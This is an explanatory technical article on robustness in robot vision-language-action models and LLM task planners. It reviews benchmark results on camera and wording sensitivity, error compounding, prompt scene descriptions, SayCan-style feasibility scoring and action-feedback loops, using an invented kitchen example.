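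Camera changes are still the hardest for several recent models. ΔWAM trails the best model in its own comparison by 14.9 points on them, which puts that model at about 76%. The changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. They include doubling the camera's distance from the scene, moving it around the scene by tens of degrees, and simply turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. An accidental knock to the camera would be at the mild end of this range.

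A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper, so its view of the object stays much the same when the room camera or the lighting changes. The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 56.4% of the camera tests, compared with 10.4% for the version without one. When Fei and colleagues replaced the room camera's picture with a black frame, three models that also had a wrist camera still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. They completed almost none when both pictures were black.

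Zhou and colleagues gave the most direct demonstration of memorised positions, a problem that better cameras do not solve. In a scene where the robot had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket, they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when objects were moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4. In the kitchen example, an arm like this would reach for the place where the scarlet mug used to be, even if a person's hand were there now.

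Changes can also make each other worse. When Fei and colleagues applied them in pairs, success fell further than the separate effects would predict. A lab that tests its robot with a moved camera and with dimmed lights, but never both together, may therefore overestimate how well the robot will perform when both happen at once.

### Wording can matter too little or too much

In LIBERO-Plus, changes of wording did less harm on average than most other changes, because a controller that ignores its instruction is unaffected by synonyms. Such a controller also can't be directed to a different task in the same scene. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, and success fell to almost zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task.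 Zhou and colleagues likewise replaced an instruction with "xxx" and saw nearly the same movement as before.

Other tests show the opposite fault, in which a small change in wording makes the model fail most of the time. Watts and Cui compared instructions that differ by a single edit, running each one 50 or 72 times. π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" also worked every time, while the plainer "turn on the stove" worked only 6% of the time.

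The same model can have both faults, because whether it needs the instruction depends on the scene. If a scene appeared in training with only one task, the model can predict the movement from the picture alone. In LIBERO-Goal, one of the four groups, all ten tasks share a scene, so the model has to use the instruction, and it learns the particular wording it saw. Watts and Cui's results fit this explanation. For tasks included in π0.5's final training, 44% of instruction pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points, compared with 5% for other tasks.

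Watts and Cui searched for large gaps and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about 21 of their 426 pairs for π0.5 would look significant by chance. This matters little for a fall from 100% to 2%, but it makes gaps nearer to 18 points less certain.

Few of the patterns would help a person choose better words. Plain everyday names usually worked better than general ones such as "can" or "thing", and "dish" was worse than "plate" for both models tested. But mentioning that an eggplant was purple raised π0's success from 8% to 69% on one task and lowered it by 30 percentage points on another. Always naming the colour would therefore sometimes make such a model less successful.

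Watts and Cui showed videos of the tasks to acquaintances aged 11 to 85 and asked how they would request each one. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with these requests and 36.1% with the benchmark's own instructions. The second figure is based on only 12 instructions, but it is unsurprising that π0 did worse with people's own wording.

In the broadest current comparison, by Wang and colleagues, six models scored within 1.6 points of each other on ordinary LIBERO tasks but ranged from 51.2% to 82.2% on LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 paraphrased test cases. On the paraphrased set, π0.5 scored 71.3% and GR00T N1.7 scored 74.3%. Wang and colleagues regard only three of the six results as reproduced closely enough for strict comparison, but the gap among those three is still 23 points.

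Each model went through the whole test three times, and π0.5's average success rate varied by only about 0.05 points. The model may still have failed on different paraphrases each time.

A model's score on reworded instructions also depends on who wrote the paraphrases. Wang and colleagues found that the same six models averaged 84.3% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus and 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy, one of the six, came second on one and fifth on the other. A newer study, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), filters its paraphrases more strictly than Wu and colleagues did. One model writes ten candidates, a different model checks that each preserves the meaning, and a numerical similarity test removes the outliers. The remaining paraphrases can still be odd. One mentions a black bowl, followed by "its new spot is on the plate". A test full of such sentences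 measures a real sensitivity to wording, but probably overstates how often a person's instructions in a kitchen would make the robot fail.

Separating the planner from the movement model can remove much of the sensitivity to wording. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system called w²VLA, in which a high-level planner interprets the request and the movement model never receives the raw sentence. Its success rate was 88.6% with or without paraphrasing, but fell to 9.8% when the camera position changed. An operator who tested only the wording would have missed this weakness.

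Some developers show a VLM a recording of a robot and ask whether the robot completed the task, and the VLM's verdict can also depend on wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested one kind of rewording that switched the instruction between describing an action and describing its goal, roughly the difference between "put the mug on the shelf" and "the mug should be on the shelf". This rewording made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switch their verdicts between success and failure for more than half of the recordings. Both are older general-purpose models, and models trained specifically to judge robot behaviour changed their verdicts much less often.

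### How errors grow over a task

A change of input that raises the chance of error only slightly at each step can still ruin a long task. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the controller makes a mistake at a given step if it has made none so far. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is then

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-\delta)^T$$

If a robot has a 1% chance of error at each step, a 20-step task goes wrong 18% of the time and a 50-step task 39% of the time. If an unfamiliar camera angle raises the chance of error to 5% per step, the 20-step task goes wrong 64% of the time.

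Wu and colleagues give a formula that grows faster. They call $\Delta$ the probability of making a mistake over the whole task and write

$$\Delta \leq \delta T + (1-\delta)\big(\delta(T-1) + (1-\delta)\cdots\big) \approx O(\delta T^2)$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, the term $\delta T^2$ equals 4, or 400%, so it cannot be a probability. The probability of at least one error is at most $\delta T$, which is 20% here.

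The formula makes sense as a bound on the expected number of wrong steps. With probability $\delta$, the controller errs at the first step. Suppose the worst, that everything after a first mistake is also wrong. Then $T$ steps are wrong, which contributes $\delta \times T$. With probability $1-\delta$, the first step is right, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining $T-1$ steps. Each term multiplies a probability by a number of steps, so the total is a number of steps. Since $1-\delta$ is at most 1, dropping it gives a simple upper limit:

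$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \delta(1-\delta)^k (T-k) \;\leq\; \delta\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side grows with the square of $T$ because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps afterwards that the mistake can disrupt.

| Steps, at 1% error per step | Chance of at least one error | Expected wrong steps, without recovery | $\delta T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2.0 | 4 |
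| 50 | 39% | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.2 | 100 |

The assumption that a robot never recovers from a mistake is pessimistic, but one mistake does make another more likely. A model that learns from successful demonstrations is trained on few images of failures, such as a half-dropped mug, so after a mistake its next camera image is unlike most of its training images.

However, robots can recover from many errors. A VLA may send hundreds of commands during one task, and if each had a 1% chance of ruining it, hardly any task would succeed. The calculation therefore applies better to steps that the robot cannot easily undo, such as choosing which mug to hand over, than to small corrections of the arm. Consistent with this, VIMA still completed almost half of the sweeping tasks when its images were rotated, but none of the tasks with a fixed order. One bad stroke need not ruin a sweeping task.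 The fixed-order task was harder to begin with, though, so recovery probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Restoring or rewriting the instruction

If a model works well with familiar wording, a second model can translate requests into that wording. Wu and colleagues tried this with VIMA on the visual manipulation task. They gave a GPT-based agent 30 examples, each pairing an original instruction with altered versions, and asked it to recover the original from a reworded one. Across 50 scenarios, VIMA succeeded 98.0% of the time with unaltered instructions. When the agent translated reworded instructions, VIMA succeeded 90% of the time after a simple paraphrase, 92% after a long one, 88% with new adjectives and 86% with new nouns. Without the agent, its success rates for the same four kinds of rewording were between 66% and 77%.

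This is a clear gain in success rate, but the test was easy. The examples covered the same task and the same four kinds of rewording the agent had to undo, and VIMA's small vocabulary meant there was always a single correct original. If a person asks for "the red mug" when there are two, there is no original wording to recover, and the robot would do better to ask which one they mean. With 50 scenarios, each success adds two percentage points, so the differences between the four kinds of rewording mean little. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether repeated runs became more alike, and restoring the wording does not correct for a moved camera.

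Watts and Cui tested a way to reword requests that does not need an original wording for reference. They measured how well the vision-language-action (VLA) model performed with thousands of phrasings, then had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 written rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish". Before the robot moves, a language model rewrites the request once according to these rules. The VLA itself stays unchanged, so operators who cannot retrain it can still use the method.

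On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, rewriting requests from ordinary people raised π0's success rate from 23.0% to about 28%. The rules account for only part of that gain, because the same language model with just one generic rule reached about 25%. π0.5 improved from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its final training but did not improve on others. Nearly all of the gain was in the average success rate. Rewriting should also make results vary less across wordings, since it can turn several requests into the same sentence, but Watts and Cui do not report that variation.

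Rewriting an instruction that is already good can make the robot less likely to succeed. π0 succeeded 36.1% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions and 30.5% after generic rewriting, though the size of the loss is uncertain because the test used only 12 instructions. The method also delays the robot's start by about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on which model does the rewriting. That delay is acceptable before a task like clearing a table, but much less acceptable when someone tells the arm to stop. All the tests were in simulation.

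A more elaborate method, CoVer, did worse in the same study. At every step it generates 8 rewordings with 5 possible actions each, and a trained checker chooses among the 40 combinations. With deliberately convoluted instructions, π0 succeeded 21.6% of the time using CoVer and 24.5% of the time on its own.

Developers with access to the weights can instead train on more varied examples. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and views. Its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, well above the newer models in the table, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With changed starting poses, it reached only 30.3%, up from 21.7%. The test used the same kinds of change as the extra training, so the 92.8% measures how well a model can learn to handle variations its developers anticipated.

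*CoTinyVLA* describes a typical way to make a model less sensitive to wording: write 20 paraphrases of each of the 40 instructions and substitute one at random 80% of the time during training. This helps but doesn't solve the problem. The π0 model that Watts and Cui tested had already had similar training, which improved its success with natural requests by about a fifth, yet the word "purple" still made a difference of 61 points.

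## Describing the scene and the robot's abilities in the prompt

Operators who cannot retrain a model can still tell it in the prompt what is on the kitchen counter and what the robot's arm can do. Without this information, an LLM relies on its training text, in which kitchens often have trays and people can carry them. A photograph helps a VLM but does not show which skills the arm has, whether the kettle is hot, or what name the robot's software uses for each mug.

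### What the prompt can contain

The shortest prompt for the invented kitchen contains little more than the request:

```
Bring me the red mug. Write a plan for the robot arm.
```

A fuller version describes the scene and the robot:

```
Request: Bring me the red mug.
Objects:
  scarlet_mug    on the counter, left of the kettle; the user's mug
  kettle         on the counter, between the mugs; boiling water
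  burgundy_mug   on the counter, right of the kettle; a guest's mug
Gripper: empty
Skills:
  locate(object)
  pick(object)              needs an empty gripper
  place(object, location)   needs the object in the gripper
  hand_over(object)         needs the object in the gripper
Limits: one arm, one object at a time; never lift the kettle.
Use only the objects and skills listed here.
```

The notes beside the skills are preconditions, which must be true before the skill can start. Each fact makes a particular faulty plan less likely:

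| Fact in the prompt | Faulty plan it argues against |
|---|---|
| No tray among the objects | `place(scarlet_mug, tray)` |
| No `carry` among the skills | `carry(tray)` |
| `hand_over` needs the object in the gripper | `locate(scarlet_mug)`, `hand_over(scarlet_mug)` |
| One object at a time | `pick(burgundy_mug)`, `pick(scarlet_mug)` |
| Boiling water; never lift the kettle | `pick(kettle)`, `place(kettle, counter_edge)` |
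| The scarlet mug is the user's | `pick(burgundy_mug)`, `hand_over(burgundy_mug)` |

A camera can't show who owns a mug, so a person has to enter that information. Without it, the model has little reason to choose the scarlet mug over the other reddish one.

A prompt can describe the same scene in several forms. A plain list ("a scarlet mug, a kettle and a burgundy mug") is easy to write but leaves out how the objects relate. Structured data, as in the fuller prompt above, gives every object a fixed name and state, so software can write the description and later compare the plan with it. A scene graph stores objects as points and relations as links between them, such as `scarlet_mug` → `on` → `counter`.

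The fourth form is a marked image. A vision program finds the objects in the photograph and draws a number on each, and the model answers `pick(1)` instead of naming a colour. This avoids having to distinguish two similar reds in words. It can also cause new errors, because a program that renumbers the objects in every photograph may put the 1 on the scarlet mug in one photograph and on the kettle in the next.

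Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, compared text and images on a small scale. They added an object that was not in the scene to a household task, then checked how often the model's answer mentioned it. Three vision-language models received the scene as an image, as text, or as both. The table shows how often, in percent, they mentioned the missing object:

| Model | Image | Text | Both |
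|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-11B-Vision | 46.9 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 33.0 | 24.1 |

Text was slightly better than an image, and both together were clearly better than either alone. The models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. The comparison had no version without scene information, so it does not show how much a description helps. It also measured the average rate of mistakes, not how much the answers varied between runs.

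### SayCan: multiplying usefulness by feasibility

An early answer to ungrounded plans kept the scene out of the prompt altogether. In SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, an LLM judges which skill would be useful and a separate model judges whether that skill would work now. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

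$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of skills and $\ell_\pi$ is the short description of a skill, such as "pick up the sponge". The first factor is the probability the LLM assigns to that description as the next step for instruction $i$. The second is the probability that the skill will succeed ($c_\pi$) in the current situation $s$. Multiplying them assumes that a skill contributes to the task only if it succeeds, and then with the probability that it was the right skill.

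The LLM does not write the plan freely. A program gives it each skill description in turn and reads off the probability, so the plan can never contain a skill that the robot lacks. The estimate of success comes from a value function, a network trained by trial and error with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the skill of picking up an object, it looks at the camera image and returns a raw value $v$, which Ahn and colleagues convert to a probability with

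$$p = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}$$

and cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the arm in the invented kitchen has just located both mugs, and its gripper is empty. With invented numbers, the next step might look like this:

| Skill | LLM probability | Raw value | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hand_over(scarlet_mug)` | 0.45 | – | 0 | 0 |
| `pick(scarlet_mug)` | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.240 |
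| `pick(burgundy_mug)` | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| `pick(kettle)` | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.035 |
| `done` | 0.05 | – | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The LLM alone would have chosen `hand_over`, which resembles the word "bring" but is impossible with an empty gripper. `pick(scarlet_mug)` has the highest product, so the program adds this step to the text, the arm carries it out, and the scoring starts again with the mug in the gripper. These steps repeat until "done" scores highest. Ahn and colleagues gave "done" a fixed value of 0.1 so that the robot would stop when no other skill was feasible.

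This method can make the robot bring the wrong mug because it is easier to reach. In the same example, if someone pushes the kettle partly in front of the scarlet mug, the raw value for picking that mug might fall to 0.29. Its chance of success is then 0.3 and its product 0.09, so the arm picks up the burgundy mug, whose product is 0.135, even though the request and the LLM's probabilities have not changed.

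In a copy of the office kitchen, at least two of three human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% without the value functions. The difference was greatest for 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot or its surroundings, such as whether it was already holding a can. SayCan planned correctly for 64% of these with the value functions and 18% without. Across all 101 instructions, the value functions halved the share of wrong plans, from 33% to 16%, but they did not nearly double the share of correct ones, although Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that estimating feasibility nearly doubles performance.

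The robot completed 74% of the instructions in the copy of the kitchen and 60% in the real one, where planning was almost as good but the movements failed more often. These are all success rates, and Ahn and colleagues did not report whether repeated runs gave the same plan. SayCan picks the skill with the highest product instead of sampling, which removes one cause of run-to-run variation. But the value functions depend on the camera image, so a small change in lighting can still change which of two close products is higher.

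This design requires access to the LLM's probabilities and a value function for every skill. Google's interface to Gemini Robotics ER 2 returns text, so developers using that model have to supply the facts in another way. Ahn and colleagues also published a simpler tabletop version that uses an object detector instead of the value functions.

### Microsoft's environment description

In *ChatGPT Empowered Long-Step Robot Control in Various Environments*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) published a set of prompts in six parts: the model's role, the robot's actions, the rules for describing the environment, the format of the answer, some examples, and finally the user's instruction with a description of the current scene. In early trials, the model seemed more reliable when it received these as six separate messages than as one long one.

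The scene description separates "assets", such as shelves and tables, from "objects" that the robot can move. Each has a state from a short list: on something, inside something, in the robot's hand, open or closed. The description contains no grip positions or arm postures. A vision system and human demonstrations supply those, and the language model only chooses the robot's actions.

The model returns a list of actions, an explanation of each, and a description of the scene as it should be after those actions. That description goes into the next prompt. If a person first asks for the juice to go on the top shelf and then asks for it to go in the bin, the second prompt already places it on the top shelf. Microsoft Research's *GPT Models Meet Robotic Applications* explains that when the conversation grows too long for the model, the software removes older text but keeps the latest scene description.

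Wake and colleagues tested the prompts on 14 kitchen chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They set the temperature to its maximum so that the output would vary, and ran each chore five times. In every trial, the same five chores succeeded and the other nine failed, a success rate of 36%.

This measures the spread between runs only coarsely. It compares only success and failure, so five failed plans for the same chore may have been five different plans. Wake and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the environment may help the model produce consistent plans, but they did not run the test without the scene description, so the stable results cannot be attributed to the description.

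The failures came more from the robot's abilities than from the scene. In VirtualHome, "Put" places an object on a surface and "PutIn" places it in a container, and the model confused them even though the prompt explained the rule. It also left out steps such as opening the microwave. In follow-up tests, Wake and colleagues renamed the actions "PutSurface" and "PutContainerWithDoor" and added an example with a microwave. Both kinds of mistake became less frequent, though they give no figures for either change. A developer who names two skills `place` and `place_in` risks the same mistake.

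The test was easier than a real kitchen because researchers chose which objects to describe, leaving out everything the chore did not involve, and because the scene changed only when the robot changed it. If a person moves a mug after the model has made its plan, the description becomes wrong, and Wake and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method.

Wake and colleagues judged all 70 predicted scenes accurate, whether or not the plan had worked. For the failed chores, "accurate" can only mean that the prediction matched the scene the plan was supposed to produce. If a plan omits the step of opening the microwave, the pie stays outside, but the next prompt would describe it as inside. A robot that reuses such predictions needs a way to correct them using what actually happened.

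### Scene graphs for larger spaces

A kitchen counter fits into a few lines of text, but a house or an office building does not. Planners for larger spaces therefore often use a scene graph arranged in levels, such as building, room, furniture and object. In the invented kitchen, part of it could look like this:

```
house
  kitchen
    counter:   scarlet_mug, kettle, burgundy_mug
    cupboard:  closed, contents unknown
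  living_room
  bathroom
```

Because the graph has levels, a program can give the model only part of it. For a house with ten rooms and 50 objects in each, a full description has 510 entries, counting the rooms. A program can instead show the model the ten room names, let it choose the kitchen, and then show it the 50 objects there, so the model receives only 60 entries. Ordinary route-planning software can find the way from room to room, so the language model has fewer steps to write.

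Rana and colleagues used scene graphs in SayPlan (2023), which connected GPT-4 to a robot arm on wheels. In *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics*, Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024) cite it as an example of how planning with language models can extend to large spaces and many tasks, with the planner working through subtasks one at a time towards the original goal. Later work includes *OntoPlan* (2026), which bases its scene representation on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them.

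A graph also records facts that a flat list tends to lose. If the mug is in a closed cupboard, the link between them shows that the robot has to open the door first. But hiding most of the house makes the plan depend on which room the model chooses to open first. If the user left the mug in the living room and the model opens only the kitchen, the model has to plan without any information about the mug. The model can also choose different rooms on different runs, so a smaller prompt does not necessarily make the plan more repeatable.

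### What happens when parts of the prompt are removed

Ahn and colleagues tested what the examples in SayCan's prompt contribute by removing them. Each example showed a request and a correct plan. The test used 50 instructions and a text-based simulator that supplied suitable chances of success for the skills.

| Examples in the prompt | Right skills, with or without "done" | Right skills, ending with "done" |
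|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 76% | 68% |
| 4 | 84% | 82% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 17 | 88% | 88% |

With no examples, the LLM found the right skills for about half of the instructions but rarely stopped afterwards. One example corrected most of that, and using more than four examples helped only a little. With 50 instructions, the difference between 82% and 80% is one plan. The table again shows success rates, not agreement between runs.

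The examples could also mislead the model. Ahn and colleagues noticed that if too many were about apples, the model's probabilities for apples were skewed during planning. An operator who adds an example about a scarlet mug to every prompt may therefore get better results now but the wrong object when somebody asks for a glass.

In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed parts of a prompt that had GPT-4 directly control the 12 joints of a four-legged robot, ten times per second of simulated time. One half of the prompt described the task, the meaning of the numbers, the order of the joints and how the controller worked. The other half listed the robot's sensor readings and joint commands for the last 50 steps, starting with data from a controller that could already make the robot walk.

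The prompt needed both the description and the numbers. With the numbers but no description, the robot had very little chance of walking, and it did best with the full description. A longer history of readings and commands also worked better than a shorter one. When the prompt listed past commands but no sensor readings, the robot could not walk. Each version of the prompt had only five ten-second trials, so one more fall changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and small differences between versions mean little.

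The same numbers could also work or fail depending on how they were written. In a separate test, with trials of 20 seconds and a smaller set of sensor readings, the results were:

| Format of the numbers | Tokens in the prompt | Average share of time before a fall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4,947 | 14% | 0% |
| Shifted to positive values | 5,117 | 9% | 0% |
| Converted to whole numbers | 3,135 | 70% | 60% |
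| Decimals dropped, then converted to positive whole numbers | 3,135 | 50% | 20% |
| Converted to positive whole numbers | 3,135 | 72% | 60% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-4 splits text into tokens. A whole number between -300 and 300 is one token, while a decimal such as 0.137 takes several, which probably makes it harder for the model to relate one value to another. The finding should also apply to coordinates in a planning prompt, though this needs testing, because "x = 412 mm" and "x = 0.4120 m" give the same position in different tokens.

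This experiment was run only in simulation. GPT-4 was too slow to control a moving robot, so the simulator had to pause for each answer. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and measured walking time and success, not how similar repeated runs were. They call their prompt design fragile because minor changes to it could make the robot walk much worse. The model can be as sensitive to the wording of the facts in a prompt as it is to the wording of the request.

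### When the description and the task do not match

A model can still name things that are not in the description in its prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, with 12 language models and 2,574 prompts based on two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a household task and a list of the objects present, with their current and possible states. The model had to translate the task into a formal goal, such as "the book is on the shelf", for a planner to carry out.

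They then introduced four kinds of mismatch. They added an absent object to the task, removed a necessary object from the scene, replaced the names in the scene with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. The table shows what percentage of the objects in the model's answers did not exist in the scene, for five of the models in VirtualHome:

| Model | No mismatch | Absent object in task | Object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
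|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |

These models rarely invented anything when the list matched the task, but most of them filled in what the task seemed to need when it did not. Asked to put a book on a shelf in a scene with a scanner, a table and a floor, one model gave the goal as the book being on the shelf, although the scene had neither. When asked to wash clothes, a model invented the missing washing machine but not the missing soap, perhaps because clothes and washing machines often appear together in its training text.

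Gemini 2.5 Flash invented objects more often when it reasoned before answering. In the unrelated scenes, it invented 36.0% of the objects with its "thinking" mode on and 18.4% with it off. In BEHAVIOR, where the tasks are simpler, the figures were 12.6% and 0%.

Not every invented object would lead to a dangerous action. One task told the robot to avoid bumping into a printer that was not there, and the model included "do not touch the printer" in its goal. Chakraborty and colleagues count this as an invented object, but avoiding a missing printer does no harm. If the goal instead uses a synonym, such as "bucket" for a "pail" in the scene, a person would understand, but the robot's software may find no object called "bucket" and stop.

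All of these models are old, and current ones may invent fewer objects. The figures are also average rates of invented objects in simulation, so they don't measure how much results vary between runs. The experiment is still a good template for testing a new model, because an operator can remove the mug from the list and check whether the plan still includes picking it up.

The description can also be wrong. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, the list defined what was present, but on a real robot a perception program has to write it. If that program labels the burgundy mug `scarlet_mug`, the prompt states the mistake as fact, and the model can return a valid plan that brings the wrong mug every time. Ahn and colleagues traced 35% of SayCan's errors to the estimates of what was feasible and the other 65% to the language model.

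Perception can also make plans less repeatable. If steam or a reflection makes the detector miss the kettle in one photograph out of ten, the model receives two different prompts for a kitchen that looks the same to the user, and its plan may change. The prompt also changes slightly when a measured position goes from 412 to 413 millimetres. Rounding positions to the nearest centimetre usually keeps the text the same, but the position of a mug close to a rounding boundary will still switch between two values.

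### Filtering, checking and restricting the output

A shorter description leaves fewer irrelevant objects for the model to use. Microsoft's test kept only the objects that each chore involved, which a person could identify because they had already worked out the correct actions. On a working robot, another program or model has to select the objects before there is a plan. In the invented kitchen, a filter that kept only what the task mentions would keep the mugs and remove the kettle, the one object that could scald somebody. A better rule would keep the objects that match the request and anything that the arm could hit or that could injure someone.

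The robot's software can also compare the plan with its own records before anything moves. It would reject the plan `pick(scarlet_mug)`, `place(scarlet_mug, tray)`, `carry(tray)` because there is no tray in the scene and no `carry` in the list of skills. It can check preconditions by going through the steps and updating a simple record. After `pick(scarlet_mug)`, the gripper is full, so a following `pick(kettle)` is invalid. Because these checks run outside the model, they do not rely on it having read the list correctly.

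Comparing names exactly will also reject harmless synonyms. A table of alternative names can fix this, for example by translating "bucket" into `pail`. But "red mug" could refer to either mug in the kitchen, so a table that always translates it into `scarlet_mug` may select the mug the user didn't mean.

After a rejection, the software can ask the model for a new plan. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of message on three smaller models. One gave only general guidance, and the other named the invented objects. When the task had mentioned an absent object, naming it reduced the share of invented objects from between 25.6% and 27.1% to between 2.0% and 4.4%. With an unrelated scene, the same message was less effective:

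| Model | No message | General guidance | Invented objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 50.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

In the first case, the model only has to leave out an unnecessary object. In the second, no correct plan exists, so the model would have to give up. The software therefore has to check the new plan too and stop after a fixed number of attempts.

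A stricter method prevents invalid skills from appearing at all. While the model is writing, the decoder gives a probability of zero to every token that would lead to an invalid name, and divides the rest among the valid ones. If $V$ is the set of valid options and $p(a)$ the model's original probability for option $a$, the new probability is

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in V} p(b)} \quad \text{for } a \in V$$

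Suppose the model gives 60% to `carry(tray)`, 30% to `pick(scarlet_mug)` and 10% to `pick(burgundy_mug)`. After the restriction removes `carry(tray)`, the probabilities for the two mugs become 75% and 25%. The plan is now valid, but the operator can no longer see from it that the model's first choice was impossible, which might have been a sign that the model had misunderstood the scene. Recording the original probabilities, where the interface provides them, preserves this information.

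SayCan produced fewer correct plans without information about the scene, even though every step was still a skill the robot had. With value functions, which supply that information, 84% of its plans were correct. Without them, choosing the most probable skill from the list gave 67%, and letting the LLM write freely and then replacing each step with the most similar skill gave 74%. These two methods differed by only seven of the 101 instructions, which is too few to show which is better.

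The list of valid options should also include a way to decline, such as `cannot_do(reason)`. Otherwise a restricted model has to choose some action even if the mug is missing. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes declined without such an option, for example by answering that a phone was not in the list of objects. But models also replaced the missing object with one that was present. One of the stronger models turned on the shower when asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none. The shower was in the scene and could be turned on, so a check of names and skills would have accepted the plan.

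## Returning the results of each action to the model

A description of the kitchen can become outdated as soon as the arm moves. If the gripper misses the scarlet mug and pushes it along the counter, a model that received only the original description may still call `hand_over(scarlet_mug)` even though the gripper is empty. To avoid this, developers add the result of each action to the prompt before they request the next action.

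*Inner Monologue* (2022), an early version of this feedback loop, tested whether an LLM could use feedback in ordinary language without further training. The feedback included reports of success, descriptions of the scene and comments from people. It helped robots complete more instructions on a simulated tabletop, on a real tabletop and in a real kitchen. The gain was in average success, which does not measure how much repeated runs agreed.

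### The loop step by step

A simple version of the loop looks like this:

```
record = request, scene description, list of skills
failures = 0
while failures < 3:
    action = the model's next action, given the record
    if action is "done" or "cannot_do": end the task
    result = outcome of running the action
    scene = new observation
    add action, result and scene to the record
    if result is a failure: add 1 to failures
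stop the arm in a safe position and call a person
```

In the invented kitchen, the first `pick(scarlet_mug)` might return "failed, gripper empty" and a new photograph showing the mug three centimetres further left. The model can then locate the mug again, pick it up and hand it over. The program also needs a limit on the total number of actions, because a model can keep repeating an action that succeeds but brings it no closer to the goal.

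The results can take several forms, and each leaves something out:

| Kind of report | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | `pick(scarlet_mug)`: failed | Why it failed |
| Updated state | `scarlet_mug`: 3 cm further left; gripper: empty | Whether the arm can reach the new position |
| Error message | `hand_over(scarlet_mug)`: no path, arm would hit the kettle | Whether anything else has moved |

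An error message can come from a simulator or a motion planner, the software that calculates a path for the arm. Mandi and colleagues used such messages in RoCo, their system for several robot arms, to correct plans before anything moved. Software checked that each plan had the right format, followed the rules of the task, set targets the arms could reach, and avoided collisions. If a check failed, the system added the reason to the prompt and the models tried again, up to a fixed number of times.

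Mandi and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. In one version the models learned only that the plan had failed, without the reason, but had twice as many rounds to finish. Another version left out the record of earlier rounds. The table shows success rates in percent over 20 runs per task with GPT-4:

| Task | Full prompt | Without reasons for failure | Without earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
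| Pack groceries | 44 | 35 | 48 |
| Arrange cabinet | 75 | 70 | 100 |
| Sweep floor | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Make sandwich | 80 | 35 | 33 |
| Sort cubes | 93 | 53 | 73 |
| Move rope | 65 | 45 | 65 |

The reasons for failure clearly helped with the sandwich and the cubes. The other differences in that column are small for 20 runs. Mandi and colleagues print a ± value beside each rate, such as 65 ± 11 for moving the rope, but these values match the statistical uncertainty of an average over 20 trials and do not measure how much the plans differed.

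### Household plans from vague requests

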